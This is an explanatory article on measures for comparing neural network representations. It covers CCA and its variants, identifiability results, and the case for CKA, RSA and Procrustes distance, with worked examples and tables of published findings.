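# Comparing the internal representations of neural networks: which differences to ignore, and what is lost by ignoring them

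## Why two networks cannot be compared neuron by neuron

Comparing neural representations means measuring how similar two neural networks are internally, rather than in their outputs. Machine-learning researchers do this to track how a network changes during training, to see how width, depth or a change of data affects it, and to check how closely a small network trained to imitate a large one resembles it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty such measures. Neuroscientists compare networks with brain recordings in much the same way, and several of the measures come from neuroscience.

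Two networks given the same inputs produce activations with no common coordinates, so anyone using these measures must first decide which differences to ignore. Most of the disagreement in the field is about that decision.

### Activations and the representation matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using weights adjusted during training, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation for that input.

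Running N inputs through a network and recording the activations of one layer with D neurons gives a matrix R with N rows and D columns, which Klabunde and colleagues call the representation of the model at that layer. Each row is the layer's response to one input, a point in D-dimensional space, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. A second network run on the same inputs gives another matrix, R′. Row 3 of both matrices belongs to the same photograph or sentence, but the columns don't correspond in this way, and R′ may have a different number of them. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) say in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that a dimension of one network has no counterpart in a second.

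One reason is that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the input, the Ws and bs are learned weights and constants, and φ acts on each neuron separately. Shuffling the rows of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way reorders the neurons but leaves the output unchanged for every x. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and because training starts from random weights, nothing steers two networks towards the same order.

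Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow other changes besides renumbering neurons that leave the output the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes these changes. The residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, can be rotated in any way if the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate. In an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, certain weight matrices come in pairs, and multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the output the same. After accounting for such symmetries, Theus and colleagues could blend the weights of separately trained GPT-2 models along a straight line with little or no loss of performance. Much of the apparent difference between those networks therefore came from differences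 that don't affect the output.

Networks trained separately are not shuffled copies of each other. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, found that almost no single neuron, or small set of neurons, had a match in a second network. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matches under favourable conditions, using five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. They recorded every neuron over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and searched the other models for each neuron's most correlated partner. They then subtracted the correlation that a randomly rotated layer would have given, and counted a neuron as universal if more than 0.5 was left. In the medium-sized model 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1 per cent, and in the small one about 4 per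 cent did. The cut-off is a convention, and the count depends on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, got 5.7 per cent at 0.5, but 11.3 per cent at 0.4 and 2.4 per cent at 0.6.

Most neurons in one network have no counterpart in another, but a minority do, and that minority may matter a good deal. When Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of these "universal" neurons to zero, the model's predictions shifted substantially, whereas silencing all the others changed little. This result comes only from small models. In larger models, a smaller share of neurons have counterparts. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match across language models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The count grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised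 to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so ten times the neurons brings only three to five times the matches.

The residual stream shows a weaker regularity, even though the mathematics would allow any rotation. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched units between a small reference model and a range of other language models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every pair. The best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than either. They call the axes "partially canonical" and point out that a measure that ignores rotation cannot detect this part of the agreement.

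### What a measure ignores

A similarity measure turns two representations, R and R′, into one number, the similarity score. The measure is invariant to a kind of change if making that change to either representation leaves the score the same. Klabunde and colleagues describe six kinds of change that recur in the literature. Each kind forms a group in the mathematical sense, meaning that combining two changes of that kind, or undoing one, gives another change of the same kind.

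| Change | What it does to the matrix | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders the columns | Distances and angles between inputs; each neuron's responses, in a new position |
| Rotation and reflection (orthogonal) | Multiplies R by an orthogonal matrix Q | Distances and angles between inputs |
| Invertible linear | Multiplies R by any invertible matrix A | The set of possible weighted sums of neurons; in general neither distances nor angles |
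| Affine | Multiplies R by A and adds the same vector to every row | The set of possible weighted sums plus a constant |
| Overall scaling | Multiplies every entry by one positive number | Angles, and the ratios between distances |
| Translation | Adds the same vector to every row | Distances, but not angles measured from the origin |

Most of these types of change are special cases of another. Every permutation is an orthogonal change, every orthogonal change is an invertible linear one, and every invertible linear change is affine. Overall scaling is an invertible linear change and translation is an affine one, though neither is orthogonal. A measure invariant to all affine changes therefore ignores every change in the table.

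By definition, if a change permitted by a measure's invariance turns R exactly into R′, the measure must give the pair the same score it gives R compared with itself, so it cannot tell them apart. Klabunde and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, one that assigns every picture to "cat" with certainty and another that assigns every picture to "dog". A measure that ignores the order of columns would count their outputs as identical, which is absurd because each output column has a fixed meaning. Ignoring the order of hidden neurons is usually sensible, but it is an assumption about the case at hand. Some word representations, for instance, have an axis built to run from "dark" to "bright", and ignoring rotations there would be a mistake.

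Weighting, like invariance, is one of three ways a comparison loses information. A measure may be sensitive to every direction in the space but give very little weight to some, usually those along which the activations vary least. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) demonstrates this by starting from random noise and adjusting it until it scores as similar to a reference dataset. The resulting data could score high on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure, without encoding the task variables. In a test with two directions of unequal variance, the lower-variance direction appeared only once the CKA score was already high. It appeared earlier with Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation. When the variances were roughly equal, the measures captured both directions.

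Low-variance features can still be important. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that the emphasis on high-variance features can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how similar two systems' computations are. *Representation biases* (2025) gives an example of overestimation, in which models trained on several tasks looked very similar to models trained on the easy task alone. It likens the resulting habit of studying whichever features give strong signals to a "streetlight effect".

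The remaining loss comes from reducing the comparison to one number, since many small mismatches and one large mismatch can yield the same score. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) objects that the usual measures do not identify what makes two models alike or different, or which part of a representation leads them to different decisions. This loss is the easiest to repair because a researcher can report the parts of a score along with the total, whereas recovering what an invariance has removed requires a different measure.

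### Function, behaviour and strategy

Whether any of this matters depends on what the comparison is for, and it helps to distinguish function, behaviour and strategy. For example, two programs might check a list for duplicates in different ways. One sorts the list and looks for equal neighbours, so that 3, 7, 3, 5 becomes 3, 3, 5, 7 and the two 3s are adjacent. The other counts how often each value occurs and looks for a count above one. The programs use different strategies to compute the same function, the mapping from lists to "yes" or "no". Their behaviour, meaning their outputs on the lists they actually receive, is therefore also the same.

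A crude program that outputs "yes" for every list of more than ten items would pass a test in which all the long lists contain duplicates and none of the short ones do, yet it computes a different function. The sorted list and the finished tally contain the same information, since one can rebuild either from the other. A comparison that measured only what information is present would therefore find no difference between sorting and tallying, which are plainly different procedures.

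Gurnee and colleagues similarly distinguish networks that produce the same outputs from networks that compute them by the same steps. They treat whether the representations hold the same information and whether individual components do the same job as further, separate questions.

If two networks differ in their outputs, Klabunde and colleagues reason, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Matching outputs are much weaker evidence that the representations are similar, because dissimilar representations can produce the same outputs, and the outputs may match only because the test inputs were easy.

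### Four inputs and two neurons

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs, A to D, produce the activations in the "original" column below. The other columns show the same layer after a 45-degree rotation and after a tenfold stretch of the first neuron.

| Input | Original | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (10, 1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (10, −1) |
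| C | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−10, 1) |
| D | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (−10, −1) |

The original points are the corners of a square with sides of 2 and diagonals of 2.83. The first neuron separates A and B from C and D, and the second separates A and C from B and D.

Rotation preserves every distance but changes the single-neuron responses. The first neuron is now positive for B, negative for C and zero for the other two, and neither neuron on its own separates A and B from C and D. A linear readout (a weighted sum of the activations) still does. With a weight of 0.71 on each neuron, the sum is 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, the same values the first neuron gave originally. The squared weights still add up to 1, so a penalty on them would not increase. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, state that, in general,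 rotation and translation do not affect the accuracy of a linear readout that has a constant term and is fitted with a penalty on its squared weights.

Stretching, by contrast, leaves each neuron's pattern of responses to the inputs unchanged apart from scale, but it changes the distances drastically. A was 2 away from both B and C. After the stretch, it is still 2 away from B but 20 away from C.

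Every linear readout that was possible before the stretch is still possible, since a weight of 0.1 on the first neuron undoes it. But the stretch changes how easily a readout can recover each property. Suppose we fit the readout by minimising the average squared error plus the sum of the squared weights. In the original and rotated versions, a readout with targets of 1 and −1 produces only 0.5 and −0.5 for either separation. In the stretched version, it produces 0.99 and −0.99 when separating A and B from C and D, but still 0.5 and −0.5 for the other separation. The stretched version is therefore equivalent to the original if all that matters is what a readout could recover, but not if it also matters whether the readout can do so with small weights.

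In all three versions, no linear readout can determine whether the two original activations have the same sign, a property that groups A with D and B with C. A and D have the same midpoint as B and C, so any weighted sum has the same average over both pairs, and no invertible linear map can change that. A nonlinear step can separate the pairs, but the rotation affects which step works. In the rotated version, the absolute value of the first neuron is enough, since it is 0 for A and D and 1.41 for B and C, while in the original every absolute value is 1. A later layer with suitable weights could rotate the activations before applying its nonlinearity, so whether this difference should count depends on what comes next in the network.

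### Four views on what to ignore

One view is that a comparison should ignore any difference a linear map can undo, as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) calls such measures the most natural choice for studying how far representations are identifiable. A second view is that distances between inputs should count, so a measure may ignore rotation and overall scale but not uneven stretching. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued for this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper behind CKA. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates tables of distances, rests on a similar idea. Researchers who want to match single neurons or features hold a third view, that the axes themselves carry meaning. They require a one-to-one pairing of neurons, which Williams and colleagues (2021)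 call the most stringent notion of similarity in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. A fourth view is that only what the network can use should count. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this precise by choosing a family of predictors and testing whether they can reconstruct each representation from the other.

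## The view that anything a linear map can undo should be ignored

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced the use of CCA to compare neural networks. They treat a layer as the set of all weighted sums of its neurons' responses to the chosen inputs. On this definition, two layers are the same if they yield the same weighted sums, even if their individual neurons respond differently.

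### The compensating-weights argument

The case for this definition is that the next layer usually uses only weighted sums of the activations. If activations X feed a fully connected layer, that layer computes φ(XW + b), where W and b are its weights and constants. Replacing X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and W with A⁻¹W doesn't change the layer's output, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. The output of the whole network therefore stays the same too.

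In the four-input example, suppose a neuron in the next layer adds twice the first activation to three times the second. For input A, with activations (1, 1), the sum is 5. After the tenfold stretch, the activations are (10, 1), and weights of 0.2 and 3 give 5 again. These weights also reproduce the original sums for B, C, D and any other input. A measure that scored the two versions as different would register a difference that has no effect on any output. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) give much the same reason for using CCA in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*.

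This is a strong argument, but it only applies when the next layer's weights compensate. A measure applied to a single layer does not use those weights. If the first neuron is ten times larger and the weights stay at 2 and 3, the sum for input A is 23, and the network may well behave differently. A measure that ignores invertible linear maps still gives the two representations a perfect score. The argument also inserts the map A after the layer's nonlinearity, and a network cannot in general produce XA by adjusting its earlier weights.

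### How CCA works

CCA takes two representations X and Y of the same inputs and proceeds as follows.

1. Subtract its mean from every column.
2. Find the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Their correlation, ρ₁, is the first canonical correlation.
3. Find the next most correlated pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer. Continue until the smaller layer has no directions left.
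4. Average the canonical correlations, or their squares, to get a score between 0 and 1.

In practice, the canonical correlations can be computed without a search. They are the singular values of Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2), where Σxx and Σyy are the covariance matrices of the two layers and Σxy holds the covariances between them. The outer factors "whiten" each layer, rescaling it so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions correlate. Whitening removes any stretch or shear, leaving at most a rotation, which does not change the singular values.

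In the original version of the four-input layer, the two neurons are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Each correlates at 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron of the rotated version, so matching single neurons would suggest a partial resemblance. But the four correlations form a rotation matrix, whose singular values, the canonical correlations, are both 1. For the stretched version, the covariances with the original are 10 and 1. Whitening divides the first by 10, so the canonical correlations are again both 1. Both versions therefore score 1 against the original.

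### Discounting small and noisy directions

The plain average weights every direction equally. Raghu and colleagues show why this is a problem by comparing a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional ones. Both larger layers contain the small layer's 50 directions, but the other 150 are noise in one and useful in the other. In both comparisons, CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 and zeros for the rest, although the small layer captures everything that matters in the first larger layer and misses most of it in the second.

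Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, and keeps just enough of them to account for 99 per cent of the variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and takes the average correlation as the score. To check that the resulting directions matter, they trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to its top 25 SVCCA directions, the network kept nearly all its accuracy without retraining. Accuracy was much lower when they kept the same number of single neurons, chosen either at random or for high activity, which is some evidence that subspaces are a better unit of comparison than single neurons.

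Because of the extra step, SVCCA ignores a linear map only if the map leaves the retained directions unchanged. For example, one version of the four-input layer might have its first neuron stretched tenfold, and another its second. In each, the stretched neuron accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01 per cent, so a 99 per cent cut on variance keeps only that neuron. The two retained neurons are uncorrelated, so SVCCA gives the two versions a score of 0, while CCA gives them 1.

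Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues proposed, keeps every canonical direction and takes a weighted average of the correlations ρᵢ. For each canonical direction hᵢ of the first layer, it adds up the absolute inner products between hᵢ and the columns of that layer. These sums, divided by their total, are the weights αᵢ, and the score is Σαᵢρᵢ. Morcos and colleagues had noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had levelled off, and they interpreted the directions that had not settled as noise. In an artificial test with 200 neurons, some sharing a signal between two layers and the others carrying unrelated noise, the plain average fell sharply as the share of signal neurons shrank. The weighted average hardly changed, and SVCCA was in between. The test was set up in a way that favours weighting, though, because the noise was much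 smaller than the signal.

The weighting can change a finding. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, either with the true labels or with one fixed random shuffle of them. In the later layers, networks trained on true labels were more alike than networks that had memorised shuffled labels, and the memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on true labels. The plain average showed the same broad pattern but did not show the rise in similarity among the true-label networks in the final two layers.

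Projection-weighted CCA gives 1 for both the rotated and the stretched versions of the four-input layer, because every ρᵢ is 1 and the weights make no difference. When the correlations are unequal, the score depends on which layer supplies the weights. It also depends on the axes, so even a rotation can change it, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out. Both repairs assume that large directions matter more. The compensating-weights argument gives no reason to believe this, because a later layer can multiply a small direction by a large weight.

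### Support from identifiability theory

The compensating-weights argument shows that an invertible linear change can leave the output unchanged, but it does not rule out nonlinear changes that do the same. Identifiability theory, the study of how far a model's observable behaviour determines its internals, rules them out for one important layer.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) considers models that assign label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The embedding f(x) is the vector of M activations just before the output, and the unembedding g(y) is a vector of M numbers that the model stores for the label. These models include ordinary image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, where the labels are the possible next tokens. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, assigns the same probabilities as the first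 to all labels for every input. Then, under one further condition, there is a single invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = Af(x) for every input x.

The proof starts with the ratio of the probabilities of two labels, a and b. The normalising constant cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves (g(a) − g(b))·f(x), which must equal (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) because the two models agree. M such pairs of labels give M equations, which can be written together as Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between label vectors. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), and the matrix multiplying f(x) is the same for every x.

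The further condition, called diversity, is that such invertible matrices exist, which requires at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, but a ten-class classifier with 512 neurons in its last layer does not. The theorem also assumes exactly equal output distributions and representations of the same dimension.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) later dropped the diversity requirement for next-token predictors and characterised which models share an output distribution without it. They studied linear regularities, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either all models with a given output distribution have such a regularity or none do. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that a classifier with enough capacity does best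 by learning a representation that recovers, up to a linear mixing, the hidden variables behind the data that are relevant to classification.

For earlier layers, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that if a network's outputs are identifiable, its intermediate representations are nearly identifiable, up to rotation, reflection and translation. The remaining mismatch is at most a constant times √(2L + L²), where 1 + L is the largest factor by which the later layers may stretch or shrink small distances. They concede that this condition is hard to test. It also excludes the large compensating stretches on which the case for CCA relies, so the theorem gives no reason to ignore such stretches in the middle of a network.

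### When outputs are close but not equal

Separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if networks with nearly equal outputs also have representations that are close to linearly related. Whether they do depends on how one measures the difference between outputs.

The usual measure of how much two models' output distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input it is Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)), where p(y) and p′(y) are the probabilities that the first and second models give to label y. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, but labels with tiny probabilities under the first model contribute very little because each log ratio is weighted by p(y). Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have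 an arbitrarily small average KL divergence while their representations are far from linearly related.

The construction starts with a model whose embeddings form one cluster per label, each closest to its own label's vector. A second model has the same clusters and label vectors in a different arrangement, so "cat" may be between "dog" and "horse" in one model and between "ship" and "truck" in the other. Both models give the same top label for every input and differ only in the runners-up. Lengthening all the label vectors shifts probability from the runners-up to the top label in both models, which shrinks the KL divergence but doesn't move the embeddings. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

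A similar rearrangement appeared in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings. In one, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, larger than anything in the simulation. The pair is therefore good evidence that equally accurate models can differ in their representations, but weak evidence about models whose output distributions are nearly the same.

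Nielsen and colleagues then define another distance between distributions, the log-likelihood variance distance. It measures how much the differences between the models' rescaled log-probabilities vary across inputs and across labels, so an unlikely label can count as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the dimension of the representation. This bound is informative only if 2Mε is below 1, which for a two-dimensional representation means a distance under 0.25. The distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. In experiments on artificial data, the distance and the dissimilarity both fell as the networks became wider, even where the bound was uninformative.

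*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a 2026 paper by an overlapping group, uses a simpler quantity. A logit is the inner product f(x)·g(y) before the model converts it into a probability. The logit distance d is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logit vectors, after centring each vector to sum to zero. The paper proves that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their M directions. With 50 dimensions and μ = 0.1, for instance, a squared distance of 0.5 guarantees a mean canonical correlation of at least 0.9. If μ were a hundred times smaller, the same distance would guarantee nothing.

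A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance d if every label's probability is at least τ, but the upper bound on d² is the divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising a KL divergence. The paper compared this with minimising the squared logit distance on three datasets: an artificial one, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SUB (synthetic bird pictures that are also labelled for attributes such as crest colour). The figures are averages over five teachers with five students each.

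| Dataset | Student minimises | Accuracy on classes | Mean CCA with teacher | Linear readout of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 | – |
| Artificial | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 | – |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| SUB | Squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

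The most striking result is on SUB, where the two kinds of student classify birds equally well, but a linear readout recovers the attributes from the KL students barely above the chance level of 0.03, against 0.92 for the teachers. Mean CCA differs between the two kinds of student even though their accuracy does not. On the artificial data and on SUB, however, the logit students also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so some of their advantage may come from an objective that is easier to optimise. The experiments did not include language models, where the theorem's assumptions are most likely to hold.

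The paper also gives an example of two models that have different outputs even though mean CCA is 1 for both their embeddings and their unembeddings. This can happen because CCA fits separate linear maps to the embeddings and the unembeddings, but the outputs are equal only if the two maps cancel, as A and A⁻¹ do in the compensating-weights argument. The paper therefore introduces a dissimilarity measure that derives the map between embeddings from the unembeddings, and proves that this measure is zero exactly when the outputs agree.

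### When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs

All of this assumes that there are more inputs than neurons. Suppose X and Y are two representations of n inputs, each with p ≥ n neurons and rank n, meaning that no input's row is a weighted sum of the others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al.) proves that any measure invariant to invertible linear maps then gives X and Y the same score against any third representation.

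To see why, add p − n rows to X to make a square invertible matrix X̂, and do the same with Y to make Ŷ. The matrix A = X̂⁻¹Ŷ is invertible, and X̂A = Ŷ. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. So Y is X after a change that the measure ignores, even if Y is a table of random numbers.

CCA reaches this point one neuron earlier because it subtracts the column means. With four inputs, centred columns have only three independent directions. Suppose the four-input layer gains a third neuron that is positive for A and D and negative for B and C. After centring, weighted sums of the layer's three neurons can produce every centred pattern of responses to the four inputs. The same is true of any other layer with three neurons that stay linearly independent after centring, so CCA gives the two layers a score of 1.

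The score degrades well before that limit. For two unrelated layers of p neurons with random activations on n inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation averages p/(n − 1). With 512 neurons, this average is 0.05 for 10,000 inputs, 0.51 for 1,000, and 1 for 513. Convolutional networks can easily pass the limit. A layer with 96 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 98,304 neurons, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

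### Three replies and their costs

Using more inputs works when data are plentiful and layers are narrow. When Kornblith and colleagues compared Transformers on 75,804 tokens, CCA matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks 85 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on where in each layer they took the activations. For convolutional networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each position in the image as a separate input, which reduces the 98,304 neurons above to 96 and multiplies the number of inputs by 1,024. This requires the positions to correspond, so they use it only to compare a layer with another version of itself. It also makes the comparison invariant to fewer linear maps, because the maps can no longer mix activations from different positions.

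Using fewer neurons would also restore the balance, but it introduces the opposite error. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), a paper on brain recordings, proves that CCA on a small sample of neurons systematically underestimates the similarity of the full populations. CKA has the same bias.

Another reply is to drop the directions with the least variance, as SVCCA does, until fewer directions than inputs remain. This gives up part of the invariance, and the choice of cut-off is arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on convolutional networks and found none that revealed which layers corresponded.

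Regularisation reduces the influence of small directions more gradually. "Canonical ridge" CCA adds a penalty κ on the squared weights, so a weighted sum that needs large weights to pick out a small direction counts for less. In one normalised version, a penalty of 0 gives ordinary CCA, and the result approaches CKA as the penalty grows. With κ = 4 and the column sums of squares left unnormalised, the rotated four-input layer still scores 1 against the original, while the stretched one scores 0.95. Kornblith and colleagues object that choosing the penalty by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on sample size, and that the penalty makes the meaning of "similarity" less clear. Any penalty above zero also makes the score depend on scale, which is irrelevant according to the compensating-weights argument but informative according to Kornblith and colleagues.

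## The view that distances between inputs should count

Dropping small directions and penalising large weights both make a score depend on how far the activations spread in each direction. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* treats that spread as part of the representation, so a measure should change when the activations are stretched more in some directions than in others. The width theorem does not apply to such a measure, because distances between inputs can still distinguish representations when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

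### Why stretching might matter

One argument for counting distances is that they affect how fast a linear readout learns. Suppose we train a readout on the four-input layer by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, here half the average squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance of that weight's neuron. In the original layer both variances are 1, so a step size of 1 corrects both weights in one step. In the stretched layer the variances are 100 and 1, and a step size above 0.02 makes the first weight diverge. At 0.01 the first weight is correct after one step, but the second takes 69 steps to halve its error. If training stopped early, the readout would separate A and B from C and D but would have learned little about separating A and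 C from B and D.

Rotating the layer does not change how fast such a readout learns. Kornblith and colleagues note that, for deeper networks whose starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged, while an arbitrary linear map does not. This holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, the optimiser developers usually use to train language models, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately.

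None of this refutes the compensating-weights argument, which concerns what a trained network computes and not what it is likely to learn next.

The other argument is empirical. When Kornblith and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 test images along the two largest principal components of a layer (the directions in which its activations vary most), two networks with different random starting points produced similar plots. Distances between inputs depend mainly on these large components, so they are similar across networks too. These distances are also useful. For example, some image-generation methods use distances between activations to measure how similar two images are. A measure that ignores stretching gives the same score to a pair of networks that agree only in their large components as to a pair that agree only in their small ones.

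The networks shared only about ten directions in the last hidden layer, which had 64 units. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the recurring distances may reflect little more than the class labels on which both networks were trained.

### RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers had no way of telling which unit of a model corresponded to which recording channel in a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, avoided the problem by comparing tables of distances. For each system, one computes the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, which for n inputs gives n(n − 1)/2 distinct numbers. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

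RSA(X, Y) = corr(d(X), d(Y)), where d(X) lists the distances ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for all i < j.

The name covers a family of measures, because researchers can choose both the distance and the correlation. In the four-input example, the stretch leaves two of the six distances at 2 and raises the other four to 20 or 20.1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the distances before and after the stretch is 0.50, but the rank (Spearman) correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.87.

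Linear CKA uses inner products instead of distances. After subtracting each column's mean, the matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs, and

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. The first form is the cosine of the angle between the two input-by-input matrices. The second gives the same number from the products of neurons, which is quicker to compute when there are more inputs than neurons.

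Rotation turns X into XQ, and XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so CKA between the original and rotated four-input layers is 1. For the stretched version, YᵀX has 40 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 1,600 + 16 = 1,616. The denominator is 5.66 × 400.02, so the score is about 0.71.

RSA is the same as linear CKA when it takes tables of squared distances, centred by row and column, and compares them by their cosine. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier proof that these centred tables carry the same information as the centred inner products. Nonlinear versions of CKA replace the inner product with another function of two inputs, usually the RBF kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²). A small σ makes only close neighbours count. With a large σ, the score approaches that of linear CKA, as *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*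 (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) points out.

Procrustes distance compares the activations themselves after finding the best rotation or reflection Q:

P(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖, so that P² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s,

where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. If the layers have different numbers of neurons, one adds columns of zeros to the smaller. To ignore overall scale as well, one first divides each centred matrix by its own size ‖X‖, after which the distance lies between 0 and 1.41. In the four-input example, it is 0 after the rotation and 0.67 after the stretch.

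### The layer-matching check

CKA became popular largely because of one test from 2019. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. They ran a similar test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, recording activations at four positions within each layer.

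| Measure | Correct matches, convolutional networks (%) | Correct matches, Transformers (%, range over four positions) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

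The convolutional networks had nine candidate layers, so guessing would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. The CCA family did little or no better. But the first layers of these networks had 16,384 neurons and there were only 50,000 images, so even an unrelated layer would have had a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33 with them. Much of the failure probably comes from having too few images for the number of neurons, not from ignoring distances. On the Transformers, where there were enough inputs, every measure did passably, and linear CKA did worse than plain CCA at three of the four positions.

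The exception is the better evidence for this view. At that position, the network has just multiplied each neuron by a learned factor, which stretches the representation unevenly. CCA ignores stretching, so it matched the same share of layers before and after this step, 85.3 per cent. Linear CKA matched 78.6 per cent before and 95.6 per cent after, so the learned stretch was consistent enough across networks to help identify the layer.

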